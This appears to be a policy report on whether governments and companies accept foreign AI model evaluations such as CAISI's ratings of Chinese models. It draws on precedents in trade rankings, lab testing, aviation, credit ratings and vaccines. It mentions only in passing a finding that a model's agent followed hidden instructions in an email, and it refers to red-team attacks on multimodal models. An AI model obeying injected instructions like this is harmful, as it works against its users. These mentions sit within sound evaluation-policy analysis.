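A rating can change a government's behaviour without persuading the government itself, if it persuades people whose views the government cares about. *The Power of Global Performance Indicators*, by the political scientists Kelley and Simmons, emphasises that public ratings and rankings draw the attention of domestic and international groups as well as senior officials.

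From the mid-2000s, the World Bank's Doing Business index ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) found that governments timed and chose reforms to improve their rank. In 2006 King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia said he wanted his country in the top ten by 2010. In India, a team from several government departments worked for years to raise the country's rank.

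Governments had reason to think that investors paid attention to country rankings. In an experiment with American portfolio managers, Doshi and colleagues found that a country's rank affected how attractive an investment there seemed. The equivalent audience for AI ratings would be corporate buyers or insurers. A developer that rejected a foreign rating entirely would still have to respond if its customers believed the rating.

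The US State Department's annual Trafficking in Persons Report is closer to CAISI's work, because in both cases one government judges what happens in other countries. Since 2001, the report has sorted countries into tiers according to their efforts against human trafficking. Through 2011, countries in the report were nearly four times as likely as others to make trafficking fully illegal in any given year, and countries in the bottom tier were seven or eight times as likely. The US rarely imposed the aid cuts that a low tier could bring, so much of the pressure on governments probably came from embarrassment.

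These figures account for civil liberties and several other factors, but they aren't proof that the grades caused the laws. They also combine American allies and rivals, and the more repressive governments were less likely to change their laws. China depends much less on American approval than most of the countries in the report, so its government has less reason to respond to CAISI.

When a rating is influential, countries have a reason to pressure the rater. *World Bank Rankings Promote Deregulation at the Expense of Working People* recounts that the economist Paul Romer speculated that Bank staff had manipulated Chile's rank for political purposes. In 2021, the law firm WilmerHale, working for the Bank, reported that staff had altered China's data under pressure from the Bank's leadership. The changes kept China at 78th in the 2018 rankings, when it would otherwise have fallen to 85th.

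The Bank was asking its member governments, including China, for more capital at the time. Kristalina Georgieva, its chief executive when the staff made the changes, denied wrongdoing. The investigators also found irregularities in the data for Saudi Arabia and other countries, and the Bank scrapped the index.

China had earlier led an effort to remove the rankings from the report. An international rater that needs money from the countries it rates is no safer from this kind of pressure than a national one. An AI institute that depends on developers for early access to their models faces similar pressure, though on a smaller scale.

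A rank can also change for reasons unrelated to the country. The Center for Global Development found that India's Doing Business rank seemed to move more because the World Bank had added countries than because it had changed its methods. An AI developer's rank could likewise change whenever a rater adds a competitor, so a score against a fixed standard is safer to act on.

### How Beijing has replied

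The Chinese government seems never to have replied publicly to the findings of a CAISI report. Its closest statements either respond to other American actions or came too early to be replies.

- **February 2025:** A foreign ministry spokesman, asked about the worldwide attention to DeepSeek, said China opposed "drawing ideological lines" and stretching the concept of national security, according to Global Times' *China opposes drawing ideological lines, says FM on global attention and discussion* (2025). CAISI's first report on DeepSeek was still more than seven months away.
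- **July 2026:** China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" after American officials threatened sanctions over distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. CAISI and UK AISI had published their assessment of Kimi K3 four days earlier, but the statement ignored it.
- **September 2026:** The foreign ministry rejected a US intelligence advisory that accused six Chinese companies of distillation. This was an argument about intellectual property, and it says nothing about whether Beijing accepts American safety tests.

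State media have said more, but not about test results either. In July 2026, lawmakers conducting the House inquiry into Chinese AI asked the food delivery company DoorDash for information. Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quoted Chinese commentators who called the inquiry politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies, but did not dispute any measurement of the models.

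Silence could mean that officials have no answer to CAISI's results or don't want to publicise them. Silence would fit Gruffydd-Jones's finding that Chinese state media often report general American attacks on China's human rights record but seldom report criticism of specific violations. A finding that an agent followed hidden instructions in an email is specific and hard to present as an insult to the nation.

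Beijing tends to reply in general terms even when American accusations are detailed. The September advisory named each company and the American models it had allegedly copied. The ministry spoke of China's self-reliance and addressed none of these details, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. A point-by-point reply to CAISI would therefore be unusual, and its absence doesn't show that Chinese officials privately accept the results.

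MOFCOM made one argument that fits the theory of rational disbelief. It cited nearly 200 American startups that had urged Washington not to cut off access to Chinese models. Americans who oppose an American policy sound more credible than Chinese critics of it, but these startups benefit from cheap Chinese models, so they were not speaking against their own interest.

### What American companies did

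Download figures can't show whether buyers believed CAISI. The surge that NIST reported in 2025 came too early to be a response to CAISI's findings. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites a later figure from the House inquiry, that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository of open models over the preceding year. Most or all of that year came after CAISI's first DeepSeek report, so the report didn't drive users away from Chinese models in general.

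The figure doesn't show what would have happened without CAISI's warning. A download can also lead to anything from a student's experiment to a service with millions of customers.

The inquiry itself provides better evidence of what companies do. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced the inquiry's results on November 20. Two Republican committee chairmen had examined three American companies, which gave them documents and briefings.

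| Company | Chinese models | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen | About 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summaries of about 250,000 support cases and calls a day |
| DoorDash | 25 model families, each costing at least $5,000 to run | One is part of a larger system and could take six months to replace; DoorDash could drop most of the others almost immediately |
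| Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor | A base model from Moonshot | The foundation of Composer 2, Cursor's flagship model |

The chairmen concluded that companies were choosing these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. American developers offered little competition. According to Bot Mutiny, the highest American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking the committees used, behind six Chinese models.

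Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said companies would "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money (Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). That overstates what the inquiry found. A company may take precautions against one danger and ignore others. Airbnb ran its models on servers in the United States, and the committees accepted that this substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026).

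These companies also had little information from CAISI to believe or doubt. CAISI's list of assessments covers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai but not Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb used. Global Times reported that DoorDash's founder had said the company gave simpler work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. CAISI, however, had rated only other versions of Kimi. Anysphere's customers couldn't at first have looked up a rating of the Moonshot model that Composer 2 was built on, because they didn't know about it until an independent developer identified it.

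The chairmen picked these companies as illustrations, and companies that avoided Chinese models would not have made good case studies. These examples therefore can't show how many others read CAISI's reports and stayed away from those models.

CAISI's work did persuade the chairmen. Their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, cites NIST's finding that Z.ai's latest model was the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released. They treated this as a warning and proposed barring Chinese models from federal contract work. A company that wants a strong model to find bugs in its own software could take the same finding as a reason to use Z.ai's.

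### Why other countries restricted DeepSeek

Several governments restricted DeepSeek in 2025, before CAISI had published anything about it. Most were worried about where users' data would go.

| Country | Action in 2025 | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | January: data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | Inadequate answers about what it collected and how it used the data |
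| Taiwan | January–February: barred government agencies from using it | Information security and data leaving Taiwan |
| Australia | February: banned it from government devices | National security, including foreign government access to data |
| South Korea | February: suspended new downloads of the app until April | Compliance with privacy law |
| Czech Republic | July: barred the public administration from using it | Cybersecurity and Chinese state access to data |

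CAISI tested how DeepSeek's models behave, not where its app stores people's conversations. A government could accept all of CAISI's results and still see no reason to change its policy, whether it had banned the app or allowed it. These restrictions are therefore evidence that governments distrust DeepSeek or the Chinese state, but not that they trust an American rating.

Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service came closer to CAISI's subject by questioning DeepSeek's chatbot itself. Its *Chinese Artificial Intelligence Distorts Perceptions* reports that the chatbot often refused to discuss a Chinese ambassador's 2023 claim that former Soviet republics lack effective status under international law. When the service asked about Russia's attack on Ukraine, about 80% of the answer consisted of China's official positions, though the question had not mentioned China.

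The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service agrees with CAISI that DeepSeek repeats official Chinese positions, and it tested subjects that matter to Estonians. But it gives examples without saying how many questions it asked or how it chose them. It also treats the chatbot's descriptions of its own rules as evidence of how DeepSeek built it, although chatbots often describe themselves wrongly. Estonia is also an American ally, so its agreement would do little to persuade sceptics in Beijing. The service warned about DeepSeek but did not ban it.

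### Distrust or indifference?

Some buyers keep a model that a rival country has rated unsafe because they distrust the rating, so it doesn't change their estimate of the danger. Others may believe the rating completely but have too little to lose to give up the model. Download counts can't be used to tell the two groups apart.

Suppose an unsafe model would cost a company $500,000 and using the model saves $400,000. The company should drop the model if the chance that it is unsafe exceeds 80%. After a fair rater's flag, the chance is 90% and the expected loss is $450,000, so the company drops it. After the partisan rater's flag, which the company trusts less, the chance is only 58% and the expected loss is about $288,000, so the company keeps it.

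If the company would lose only $300,000, perhaps because most of the harm would fall on other people, it would still take the $400,000 saving even if it were certain the model was unsafe. Improving the rater's reputation would not change this company's choice, but a law that made it pay for harm to others might.

The available evidence on most American companies fits indifference to CAISI's results at least as well as distrust of them. The House committees found that companies based their choices on price, customisation and performance, and none of the accounts of the inquiry describes a company rejecting CAISI's results as biased. Distrust is more plausible among Chinese officials, who have accused Washington of politicising technology, though not in response to CAISI's tests.

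An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could show procurement managers in several countries the same test results for a model, randomly attributed to CAISI, Japan's AI Safety Institute or Concordia AI. They could also vary the model's price and who would pay if it failed. If the rater's name changed managers' estimates of the danger, that would be evidence of distrust. If managers agreed that the model was dangerous but bought it anyway, the problem would lie in their incentives.

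## When do countries accept each other's tests in other fields?

Countries sometimes accept a rival's tests, usually when a mistake would do little harm or when someone they trust has checked the tester's work. In November 2021 the United States began admitting travellers vaccinated with Sinovac or Sinopharm, two Chinese vaccines that its own drug regulator had not authorised. Five years later an American regulator voted to stop accepting Chinese laboratories' tests of phones and computers.

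### How mutual recognition works

Under mutual recognition, each side accepts the other's test results or certificates without repeating the tests. For example, if a South Korean laboratory tested the radio in a phone to be sold in the United States, the United States would accept the results.

1. **Standard.** The two countries adopt the same standard or agree that their different standards are equivalent. For phones, they can also have the laboratory test against the importing country's rules.
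2. **Accreditation.** An accreditation body confirms that the laboratory is competent, usually against ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard that covers staff, equipment and methods.
3. **Peer checks.** Accreditation bodies inspect one another. Laboratories in different countries may also measure the same sample and compare results.
4. **Acceptance.** An American certifier approves the phone on the strength of the Korean report.
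5. **Suspension.** Either country can stop recognising a laboratory, or leave the agreement, if it loses confidence in the work.

A country can accept a foreign test result without accepting the decision based on it. A ministry may believe a foreign laboratory's finding that a kettle's handle reaches 55 degrees and still ban the kettle, because its own limit is 50. Under the IECEE, an international scheme for electrical safety tests, a certifier in one country uses a foreign laboratory's report to issue its own certificate, after checking any points on which national rules differ. China's certification authority joined in 1990 and is a voting member, according to the IECEE.

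Until 2015, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) accepted tests of radio devices only from laboratories in the United States or in countries with a mutual recognition agreement, according to the FCC (2026). It then began accepting tests from accredited laboratories in other countries. China has no such agreement, but by 2025 its laboratories tested 82% of electronics for the American market, while American laboratories tested about 4%, according to The Express Tribune's *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026).

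That year the FCC barred laboratories that the Chinese government owned or controlled. In October 2026 it voted to bar, from December 2028, all laboratories in countries that deny American laboratories reciprocal treatment. Its chair, Brendan Carr, said that Chinese laboratories see confidential designs months before a product's release and could steal them or pass insecure equipment. These warnings are not findings that the laboratories had falsified tests. Chinese experts quoted in *US FCC vote to bar Chinese testing labs amounts to non-market tactic* (Chi, 2026) said the ban would raise costs for American industry too.

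The FCC had also considered a fee instead of a ban. The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026) proposed charging $20,000 for a device tested in a country without an agreement. The other fees on the same schedule ranged from $35 to $140.

### Computer security certificates

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems. A laboratory examines the product, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept one another's certificates. The arrangement had 36 members after Cyprus joined in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Only some members issue certificates, and those members let certifiers from other countries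 observe their work from time to time.

Certificates carry an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7, which measures how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how secure the product is. At level 2, the laboratory studies the basic design, tests the product and searches for weaknesses that an unsophisticated attacker could use. At level 4, it also examines source code and checks how the developer protects its offices and files. A buyer learns more from a level 4 certificate, but also relies more on the skill and honesty of a laboratory that the buyer has never visited.

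The original arrangement, from 2000, covered certificates up to level 4. In 2012 the members decided to rely more on detailed requirements for each type of product, written jointly by experts from several countries. They expected this to make results easier to repeat and compare. For everything else, they planned to recognize certificates only up to level 2. Common Criteria's *CCRA Vision Statement* says two countries objected to that limit. The members kept the limit, reducing how much they accepted on trust even though most of them were friendly countries. The new arrangement was ratified in September 2014, according to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*.

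A smaller group of European countries still recognises higher levels. Spain's certificate for Huawei's EulerOS operating system is therefore recognised up to level 4 within the European group but only up to level 2 in the wider arrangement, according to the Spanish certification body (Centro Criptológico Nacional, 2025).

China is not a member of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. *Who recognizes CC certificates?*, from the CCUF, a forum of the standard's users, lists 28 earlier signatories without China, which was also not among the eight countries that had joined by August 2025. China's national standard is based on the same criteria, so the standard itself is not the obstacle. The latest edition of the national standard's part on assurance is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology* (2024).

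Chinese companies can get Common Criteria certificates abroad. The Centro Criptológico Nacional, part of Spain's intelligence service, has certified Huawei's 5G base station software at level 4. Some of the testing can take place in China, because the Spanish company Applus+ Laboratories obtained accreditation for a Shanghai laboratory to carry out evaluations. Spain still issues the certificates.

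The United States belongs to the arrangement, so it formally recognises Spain's certificate for EulerOS up to level 2. Yet the FCC bars the sale of Huawei equipment on its national security list. These positions are compatible because a laboratory can check whether one version of a program does what Huawei says it does, but not whether Huawei would follow an order from Beijing to change the next version. Spain faces the same uncertainty, but SubTel Forum reports that it has declined to label Huawei a high-risk supplier and doesn't want the European Commission to decide for it.

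Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019, when its cybersecurity agency judged that evaluating individual products mattered less than it used to and that few developers wanted it. It still accepts other members' certificates. Countries can more easily rely on foreign tests when few important decisions depend on them.

### The 737 MAX

An airliner needs a type certificate, which confirms that its design meets safety rules. The regulator in the manufacturer's country does most of the checking, and regulators elsewhere validate the result by checking only selected parts. For decades, regulators around the world placed great trust in the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, soon after the FAA certified it.

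The second MAX crash was on March 10, 2019. China, which had nearly 100 of the aircraft, more than any other country, grounded its fleet the next day, citing similarities with the crash in Indonesia five months earlier. The FAA announced the same day that the MAX was still airworthy. The European Union, Britain, Australia and Singapore grounded it on March 12, and the United States followed on March 13.

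China and the United States were in a trade war, so American officials could have dismissed China's order as politics. That became much harder when America's allies issued similar orders within two days. None of these countries yet knew for certain what had caused the crashes, but two similar accidents with a new aircraft were evidence that anyone could see.

Europe then declined to rely on the FAA's approval of the repair. EASA said it would approve Boeing's changes itself, review the flight controls more broadly than the FAA had, and keep the aircraft grounded until it understood the accidents and was satisfied with pilot training. Its own pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020. The FAA lifted its grounding that November, and EASA followed ten weeks later with some different conditions. For example, it explicitly let pilots switch off a stall warning that was sounding falsely,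 and it banned autopilot use for certain precision landings.

China approved Boeing's changes to the 737 MAX in December 2021, over a year after the FAA, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with the plane only in January 2023. Relations with Washington may have contributed to the delay, but the pandemic had also left Chinese airlines with more aircraft than they needed.

### China's C919

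The C919 is a single-aisle jet from the state-owned manufacturer Comac. China's regulator certified it in September 2022 under an aviation safety agreement with the EU that took effect in 2020, according to Avioradar. In 2025, EASA's director estimated that European approval would take another three to six years, Jennings and Xu report in *China’s C919 stuck on tarmac in Europe as certification timeline extended*.

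EASA's process has four stages: a design review, ground demonstrations, flight tests and a final check that every open problem has been resolved (Aviation A2Z, 2026). European pilots flew the C919 in China for months, deliberately putting it into stalls and spins. They found "no major hardware risks", according to two unnamed sources quoted by Chen (2026). The same sources said in July that the end of flight testing did not mean a certificate was imminent. In November, Wu (2026) still called Western validation a multi-year process.

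An agreement between regulators therefore gives a manufacturer a way to seek approval but doesn't guarantee it. China also has an aviation safety agreement with the United States, but Fortune (2024) reported that Comac's smaller ARJ21 had no American certificate after eight years of commercial flights. One reason may be that Comac hasn't pressed for one. Air Data News reports that the company has largely avoided seeking American validation of the C919 because relations between the two countries are strained.

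Regulators in Indonesia, Vietnam and Laos accept China's certification of the ARJ21 jet, now called the C909, according to AviTrader (2025). Airlines there have nine of the jets, which have carried over 700,000 passengers, according to Wu. However, an executive at the owner of Malaysia Airlines said Western certification would improve the chances of another Chinese jet, the C919 (Chen, 2026, *China’s C919 on Malaysia Airlines’ radar, but Western certification preferred*).

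Airlines can also fly an aircraft to countries that have never assessed its design. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, countries generally must accept an airworthiness certificate from the country where an aircraft is registered, if that country applies the agreed minimum standards. So Air China can fly a C919 to Mongolia without a Mongolian type certificate. Governments still close their airspace to an aircraft when they are worried enough about its safety, as Europe did to foreign airlines' MAX jets in 2019.

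### Two routes for foreign credit ratings

European banks and insurers may use a credit rating for certain legal purposes, such as calculating how much capital they need, only if it comes from an approved source. Agencies registered in the EU qualify automatically, and agencies elsewhere can qualify in two ways.

Under endorsement, a registered agency in the EU vouches for a rating that its own group issued abroad. Suppose S&P's analysts in Singapore rate a local company. S&P's European subsidiary can endorse the rating if it can show that the Singapore office works to standards at least as strict as the EU's. If that turns out to be untrue, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) can punish the subsidiary, which is within its jurisdiction.

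Under equivalence, the European Commission decides that another country's whole system of regulation is as good as the EU's. An agency from that country can then apply for certification without needing a European subsidiary. ESMA's *Article 5 Equivalence and certification based on equivalence* lists the conditions, which include supervision at home and a working arrangement for co-operation between regulators. Dagong would have had difficulty meeting the last condition, because American regulators could not be sure of inspecting its records. The law also bars agencies whose ratings are systemically important to European markets from using this route. As with the level 2 limit on security certificates, the EU is less willing to rely on a foreign judgment when more depends on it.

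The Commission recognised nine jurisdictions' credit rating rules as equivalent to the EU's in 2012. The EU later tightened its rules and held foreign systems to them from June 2018. In July 2019 it withdrew equivalence from Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore, while Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico and the United States kept it, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2019). This was the first time the EU had withdrawn such a status, according to BIIA. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice-president of the Commission, said the withdrawal set a precedent for checking that countries continued to comply, as reported in MercoPress' *EU warns Argentina and Brazil on credit agencies ratings regulations* (2019).

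Little changed for the agencies. According to A&O Shearman, only agencies from Mexico, the United States and Japan had obtained certification by that route. Rahmat Lim's *Ratings issued by credit rating agencies in Singapore* (2019) explained that Singapore's agencies were already using endorsement and could continue to do so. The limited effect on agencies probably made it easier for the Commission to be strict and gave the five governments little reason to rewrite their laws.

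Endorsement also kept British ratings in use after Britain left the EU's single market at the end of 2020. Britain had copied the EU's rules into its own law, but the Commission had made no equivalence decision, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Publishes Further Statement on Endorsement by EU Credit Rating Agencies* (2020). Differing standards can't explain why there was no decision. A government can delay a decision about a whole country for political reasons, but endorsement lets companies continue in the meantime.

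### Whose vaccine counted at the border?

During the Covid pandemic, governments had to decide within months which foreign vaccines to accept from travellers. Some early choices looked political. In March 2021, Chinese embassies offered simpler visa paperwork to people who had received Chinese-made vaccines, including applicants in the United States, where no Chinese vaccine was available.

Governments could also choose vaccines based on the World Health Organization's (WHO) emergency use listing, its judgment that a vaccine is safe, effective and well enough made for use in an emergency. WHO's experts review the trial data and the plans for monitoring side effects, and its inspectors can visit the factory, as they did for Sinopharm. WHO listed Sinopharm's Beijing vaccine in May 2021 and Sinovac's in June.

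The listing didn't oblige anyone to admit travellers. EU countries had to accept vaccines that the EU had approved, and could choose whether to accept others on WHO's list. Spain admitted people vaccinated with Sinopharm and Sinovac that June, but Germany did not. Over the following months, more governments came round:

- Australia recognised Sinovac's vaccine for travellers in October and Sinopharm's in November, after its own regulator had reviewed the data. China had imposed heavy tariffs on Australian wine and barley at the time.
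- The United States began admitting people with any WHO-listed vaccine on November 8.
- Britain added Sinopharm, Sinovac and India's Covaxin on November 22.

In the case of Russia's Sputnik V vaccine, a completed review by an outside body counted for more than a higher efficacy figure. WHO never listed the vaccine. Its inspectors had found problems at one of the factories, and it later suspended its review. The United States didn't accept Sputnik V as proof of vaccination for entry, although a trial in *The Lancet* had put its efficacy at 91.6%, compared with 51% for Sinovac in the trial that WHO cited.

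The United States still didn't adopt China's decision to use the vaccines. Its regulator never authorised either of them for Americans, and mainland China never approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for general use by its own citizens. Admitting vaccinated visitors was also fairly low-risk, because they needed a negative test before their flight.

The sharpest dispute over certificates was between two friendly countries, Britain and India. In September 2021, Britain refused to treat travellers from India as vaccinated, even if they had received Covishield, the Indian-made version of the AstraZeneca vaccine that Britain relied on. British officials said they doubted India's vaccination certificates, not the vaccine. India responded with a ten-day quarantine for British arrivals, and Britain reversed its decision within days.

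### Political alignment or verifiability?

The table compares these cases, along with the FCC's ban. Stakes are what the accepting country could lose if the foreign test were wrong.

| Case | Shared standard | Rivalry | Stakes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria members | Yes | Mostly low, but India and Pakistan both belong | Moderate, with recognition mostly limited to level 2 | Certificates accepted; governments still choose what to buy |
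| 737 MAX in Europe | Largely | Low politically, high between Boeing and Airbus | Hundreds of lives per crash | Validated in 2017, rechecked after the crashes |
| C919 in Europe | Largely | High | Hundreds of lives per crash | Extensive European tests, no certificate yet |
| Foreign credit ratings in the EU | EU rules or equivalent | Mostly low | Bank losses | Accepted by two routes; five countries lost one of them |
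| Chinese vaccines at the US border | WHO listing | High | Some extra infections | Accepted for entry only |
| Chinese tests of US electronics | American rules | High | Insecure devices, stolen designs | State-controlled laboratories barred in 2025; others accepted until December 2028 |

One explanation is that countries accept their friends' tests and refuse their rivals'. Another is that countries accept a test if they, or somebody they trust, can check it. Both predict that Canada will accept an American laboratory's report on a phone, so we can only tell them apart by looking at cases where their predictions differ.

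Political alignment predicts several of these cases poorly. If acceptance followed alignment, Europe would have waited for the FAA before grounding the 737 MAX in March 2019, and would then have accepted the FAA's judgment on the repairs. The United States would have turned away travellers with Chinese vaccines, and the EU would have withdrawn equivalence from Hong Kong before withdrawing it from Canada. Britain and India would not have quarrelled over vaccine certificates. Pakistan and India are bitter rivals, yet by joining the Common Criteria arrangement, Pakistan formally agreed to recognise certificates that India issues. However, membership doesn't show that a Pakistani ministry would actually buy an Indian-certified firewall.

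Whether one side could check the other's work explains most of these cases better. The WHO had inspected Sinopharm's factory, whereas Britain didn't trust the Indian paperwork. Before the crashes, EASA accepted parts of the FAA's work without checking them closely, but it stopped once it had reason to doubt them.

The FCC's ban on Chinese laboratories is the best evidence that political alignment affects whether countries accept each other's tests. The FCC can check a Chinese laboratory's radio measurements by buying the same phone in a shop and repeating them. This was as easy in 2026 as in 2015, when the FCC opened its system to these laboratories, but relations with China had changed far more. The FCC also wanted reciprocity, but it had accepted Chinese tests for years while China denied American laboratories equal treatment.

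It isn't yet clear whether technical concerns or political alignment better explains the delays in certifying China's C919 in Europe. EASA has good reason to test the first large jet from a manufacturer with little record in Europe, and it probably wouldn't have sent pilots to China if the outcome had already been decided on political grounds. But the certification process is also subject to bargaining. In *EU isn’t just selling aircraft to China. It’s helping strengthen a competitor*, Tang (2026) interprets China Eastern's multibillion-dollar Airbus orders, which followed the delays, as leverage. If EASA resolves every technical finding and still withholds the certificate, political alignment will be the better explanation.

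Vietnam fits neither explanation well. It has a serious territorial dispute with China and far less capacity than EASA to test an airliner, but it accepts China's certification of the C909. It may want more aircraft sooner than Boeing and Airbus can supply them.

Acceptance also depends on the stakes, because a country that slightly distrusts a foreign tester can still find it cheaper to accept the result than to repeat the test. Suppose a certificate has a 1% chance of being wrong. If it covers a router whose failure would cost $500,000, the expected loss is $5,000, so repeating the test for $20,000 isn't worthwhile. If it covers an airliner whose crash would cost $1 billion, the expected loss is $10 million, which would justify a $5 million review even of an ally's work.

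Repeating a test does not address Carr's other complaint, that the laboratory learns a product's secrets while testing it. Countries have the same worry about visits from arms control inspectors. Common Criteria evaluations above the lower levels require a developer to provide source code, and Huawei was willing to give its code to a laboratory in Spain. An American AI company would take a much greater risk by giving a Chinese institute the parameters of a closed model, because anyone who copies the parameters has the product.

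## Which countries accept each other's AI evaluations today?

No country appears to have agreed to accept another's AI evaluations in place of its own. Governments sometimes test models together and share results, but each can still ignore the others' findings. Most plans to change this are still proposals.

| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | What it means for evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| International Network | Operating since 2024 | Ten members may share results; none has to accept them |
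| EU AI Act | In force | Foreign assessors can certify some high-risk systems if their country has an agreement with the EU |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | In use, voluntary | Companies that sign it agree to use outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| US testing framework | In use, voluntary | American agencies can test top models before release |
| US–China AI dialogue | Agreed in May 2026 | No known agreement to exchange test results |
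| Singapore's accreditation plan | Proposed in 2024 | Would confirm that testers are competent |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Proposed by China in 2025 | Would align technical standards |
| Finland–Norway call | Proposed, with supporters from 29 countries | Would bring governments together when a model crosses a danger threshold |
| House committee chairmen's plan | Proposed in November 2026 | Would restrict Chinese models because of their origin |
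| Manchester Compact | Proposed by Britain in November 2026 | Would include independent checks |
| Microsoft's framework | Proposed in December 2026 | Would recognise foreign assessments that use equivalent methods |

### From a safety network to a measurement network

The International Network began with a statement governments signed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the statement set no specific goals or mechanisms. The statement listed only what collaboration "may include", such as exchanging evaluations or developing them together.

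The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced a joint mission statement and the findings of a first joint test. In the mission statement, the network said its work might include "sharing results from domestic evaluations, as appropriate". An institute can therefore withhold a result without breaking a promise, and a member that receives a result can repeat the test or disregard it.

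*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) described the Network as closer to a gathering of separate bodies than a single organization. The Network had no formal procedures for admitting members or making decisions. The paper proposed full voting membership for countries with established institutes and lower tiers of membership for others.

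In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The new name leaves out "safety", and UK AISI says the Network now concentrates on the science behind evaluation. Its stated aim is to build internationally recognised approaches to measurement, but two countries that use the same approach can still refuse each other's results.

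The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They met again in Seoul in July 2026, when they completed their first guidance for outside evaluators. They plan to work next on guidance for testing agents, according to UK AISI.

At the same time, France's institute published advice on what to test when money and staff are short. It recommends first deciding who will use an evaluation, for what decision, and which results would change that decision. This is sensible for a single institute, but it makes results harder to reuse abroad. For example, a quick test may be enough for a French ministry choosing an AI office assistant, but a Japanese power company may learn little from it about whether the same model is safe near its control systems.

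Some members also work together in pairs. CAISI and UK AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026. Japan's and South Korea's institutes held their first joint technical workshop that October, with 30 participants over two days (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*). The Korean side presented its model evaluations and its work on attacking models that handle images as well as text. Neither example amounts to recognition, because CAISI and UK AISI both helped to produce the Kimi K3 results and the workshop was an exchange of methods.

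Neither China nor CnAISDA belongs to the Network. In 2024, Adan and colleagues suggested a compromise in which Chinese scientists, university centres or technical organisations would join as associates or observers. CnAISDA would have fitted that description well. But the United States treats the Network partly as a way to compete with China. NIST includes countering "authoritarian influence" among the aims of CAISI's work in the Network.

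### The case for recognition, and its costs

The most direct proposal for mutual recognition came before the Network first met. *Safer together*, a 2024 article from The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, suggested that a model tested by one member's institute could gain credibility with all the members. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, published the article on its AI website. Mutual recognition would save institutes from repeating each other's work and developers from dealing with up to ten sets of testers.

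But repeated tests also catch mistakes. Suppose an institute has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability in a model. If three institutes test the model independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If two of them accept the first institute's result instead, the chance stays at 20%. In practice the benefit is smaller, because institutes that share methods tend to miss the same things. Still, the Network's members found the scoring mistake in their first joint exercise only because three of them had run the same test.

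*Safer together* also suggested that institutes specialise, with one focusing on technical evaluations, for example, and another on responding to incidents. It warned that relying too heavily on a partner in a critical area could be very damaging, because political shifts or diplomatic tensions might end the cooperation. Recognising another country's evaluations can create the same dependence as specialisation. A country that accepts British cyber evaluations for five years may be left with no cyber testers of its own if the two governments stop cooperating.

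Adan and colleagues explain why institutes might not share their results at all:

- **Access:** Developers give institutes access voluntarily, and may refuse if they know the results will go to other governments.
- **National security:** A report on how well a model carries out cyberattacks could help an attacker.
- **Competition:** Details of a model's design, or of the techniques that get the best performance from it, could help another country's companies build stronger models.

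They suggest that institutes might share methods for the most sensitive tests only with countries that already exchange intelligence with them. That would divide the Network, because Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, while Kenya, Singapore and the other members do not. The results that matter most to a government worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons would then be the hardest to get from abroad.

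### What European law makes possible

The EU AI Act allows mutual recognition of some AI assessments, though not of the tests this debate is mostly about. Some high-risk AI systems need approval from a notified body, an organisation that an EU government has authorised to assess products. Article 39 lets an assessor from outside the EU do this work if its country has an agreement with the EU and the assessor meets the EU's requirements or equivalent ones. The United States accepts foreign laboratories' tests of phones under similar agreements. The EU does not appear to have signed such an agreement for AI.

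The article covers assessments of particular systems, such as AI in some medical devices, but not evaluations of general-purpose models such as GPT or DeepSeek. The Act puts the duty to evaluate these models on their developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers of models with systemic risk must carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The European AI Office can investigate and fine these developers.

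Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories agree to test their riskiest models themselves and to have independent external evaluators test them too, with some exceptions, including when a company can't find a qualified evaluator. Schwab and colleagues note that the EU's arrangements do not make outside involvement compulsory.

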